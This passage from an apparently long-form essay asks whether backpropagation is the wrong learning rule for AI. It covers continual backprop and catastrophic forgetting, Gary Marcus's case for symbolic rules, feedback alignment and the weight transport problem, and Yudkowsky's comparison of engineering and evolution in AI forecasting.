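But the cure Sutton proposes is close to existing methods. He calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. It keeps ordinary backpropagation but repeatedly resets a few of the least useful hidden units to fresh random weights, so that the network always has some units ready to learn. The 2024 experiments mainly concerned networks that gradually lose the ability to learn new things, which is a different problem from forgetting old ones. Sutton and Javed also have a company to promote, and their target, a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning on 20 watts, is still a plan. If continual backprop or something like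 it turns out to be enough, the missing piece will have been a small change to the 1986 rule, and an example of how easy learning rules are to find.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks something else is missing. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks. In the ARC games, Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls this a vindication but still expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He was also responding to claims by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about Astra being AGI, a machine with general intelligence like a person's. Brockman's position does not require a further learning principle.

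Astra's rules may show that Marcus was right about what intelligent systems need, but they don't obviously support the wrong-rule view. If the network learned to write such rules through training, gradient descent produced the symbols too, without anyone designing them in. Marcus has a better case if OpenAI's engineers built in special machinery, but he notes that outsiders know little about how the system works.

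Those who expect present methods to suffice think gradient descent only has to produce a network that learns on the job in some other way, as a language model does when it picks up the rules of a game from its context. People would then never need to discover the second learning method themselves. The best objection is that models have had a lot of practice at in-context learning, yet it still captures only a quarter of the available improvement in Asawa and colleagues' tests.

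The length of the search also somewhat supports the wrong-rule view. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for 37 years, longer than the 22 years between ADALINE and Rumelhart's rule, and the field is now far larger than it was then. But for much of that time they could avoid forgetting by retraining on old and new data together, so few urgently needed a better method. Large language models, which make the need obvious, have existed for less than a decade. If a field this large failed for a few more years, that would be much stronger evidence that the missing method is hard to design.

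### Backpropagation and the brain

Biology gives another reason to think backpropagation might be the wrong rule. In the small network used earlier to explain it, the backward pass multiplied the output's error by 2, the hidden unit's forward weight. A computer can look that weight up, but signals in a brain generally cross a synapse in one direction, so the error would have to come back through another connection. That connection would need its own copy of the 2, and the copy would have to change whenever the original did. Nobody knows of a mechanism that keeps billions of such pairs equal. This is the weight transport problem, the objection Grossberg raised. It rules out the literal textbook procedure, but not every way of following a gradient.

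In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the backward pass does not need exact copies of the forward weights. They sent errors back through fixed random weights, and their networks still learned, because the forward weights gradually came to agree with the random ones. To see why, consider a chain of two linear units with forward weights w₁ and w₂, fixed backward weight b, input x and error e. For small steps, w₁ changes in proportion to −b × e × x, and w₂ in proportion to −e × w₁ × x, so b × w₂ and w₁²/2 always change by the same amount. If both weights start near zero, any growth in w₁ makes b × w₂ positive. w₂ then has the same sign as b, and the backward signal pushes w₁ in the right direction. NeurIPS's *Announcing the 2025 Sejnowski-Hinton Prize* (2025), which honours this work, describes the result as a biased but useful estimate of the gradient. It is unknown whether brains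 do anything similar, and the Rescorla-Wagner model's partial success with animals cannot settle the question, because that model has no hidden units.

### Difficulty for engineers and for evolution

Even if gradient descent turns out to be enough for AI, that would not show that learning evolved easily. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares the difficulties facing engineers and evolution, and expects engineers to have the easier task throughout. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 500,000 this takes about 875 generations. Like Carter, he uses the freely turning wheel as an example, but he points out that evolution has produced such wheels, though only a handful of times. One is in ATP synthase, a molecule that helps supply cells with energy.

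On this account, if something evolved without extraordinary luck, engineers should not find it harder than evolution did. But Yudkowsky says an engineer might also easily manage a step that was very unlikely to evolve, even one so improbable that it cut the number of planets with mice by a factor of 10⁵⁰.

Engineers had two advantages over evolution in finding learning rules. Calculus let them derive a rule on paper, whereas evolution would have had to assemble cells that carried suitable error signals. Chalmers's genetic algorithm found the delta rule without calculus, but it searched among short formulas and did not have to build anything from cells. Engineers also had brains as an example. Rosenblatt and Rumelhart knew that networks of adjustable connections could learn, so they knew they were looking for something that existed. Kelley and Linnainmaa found the backward calculation without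 that example, but they were not trying to make anything learn.

The upper limit is loose. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that natural selection went through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms before it produced humans, and a task could be far easier than that and still take engineers centuries. He finds the relative timing more informative. Evolution took much longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to go from there to *Homo sapiens*, so he would be astonished if engineers needed 80 years to reach the equivalent of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the equivalent of *Homo sapiens*.

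AI, however, has not gained abilities in the order that evolution produced them. It can do advanced mathematics but cannot yet learn continually as a squirrel does. Yudkowsky considered a similar possibility in a footnote, with machines far ahead of lizards in some respects but "missing one vital thing that mice do". Sutton in effect argues that the field is now in this position. Yudkowsky suggested that researchers facing such an obstacle could, if all else failed, study actual mice and copy them.

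AI forecasters may no longer need the evolutionary argument. Shulman and Bostrom recognised that it becomes pointless once there is enough independent reason for optimism about what engineers can achieve. Systems that do skilled work now provide much of that reason. Their artificial units are also much simpler than neurons, which makes it less worrying that early neurons might conceal some great design difficulty. Forecasters can ask directly how quickly these systems improve and whether they are getting better at the things they do badly.

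Biology still helps with those weaknesses. A three-year-old who has heard 30 million words shows that learning from so little is physically possible, no matter how much luck evolution needed to produce intelligence.
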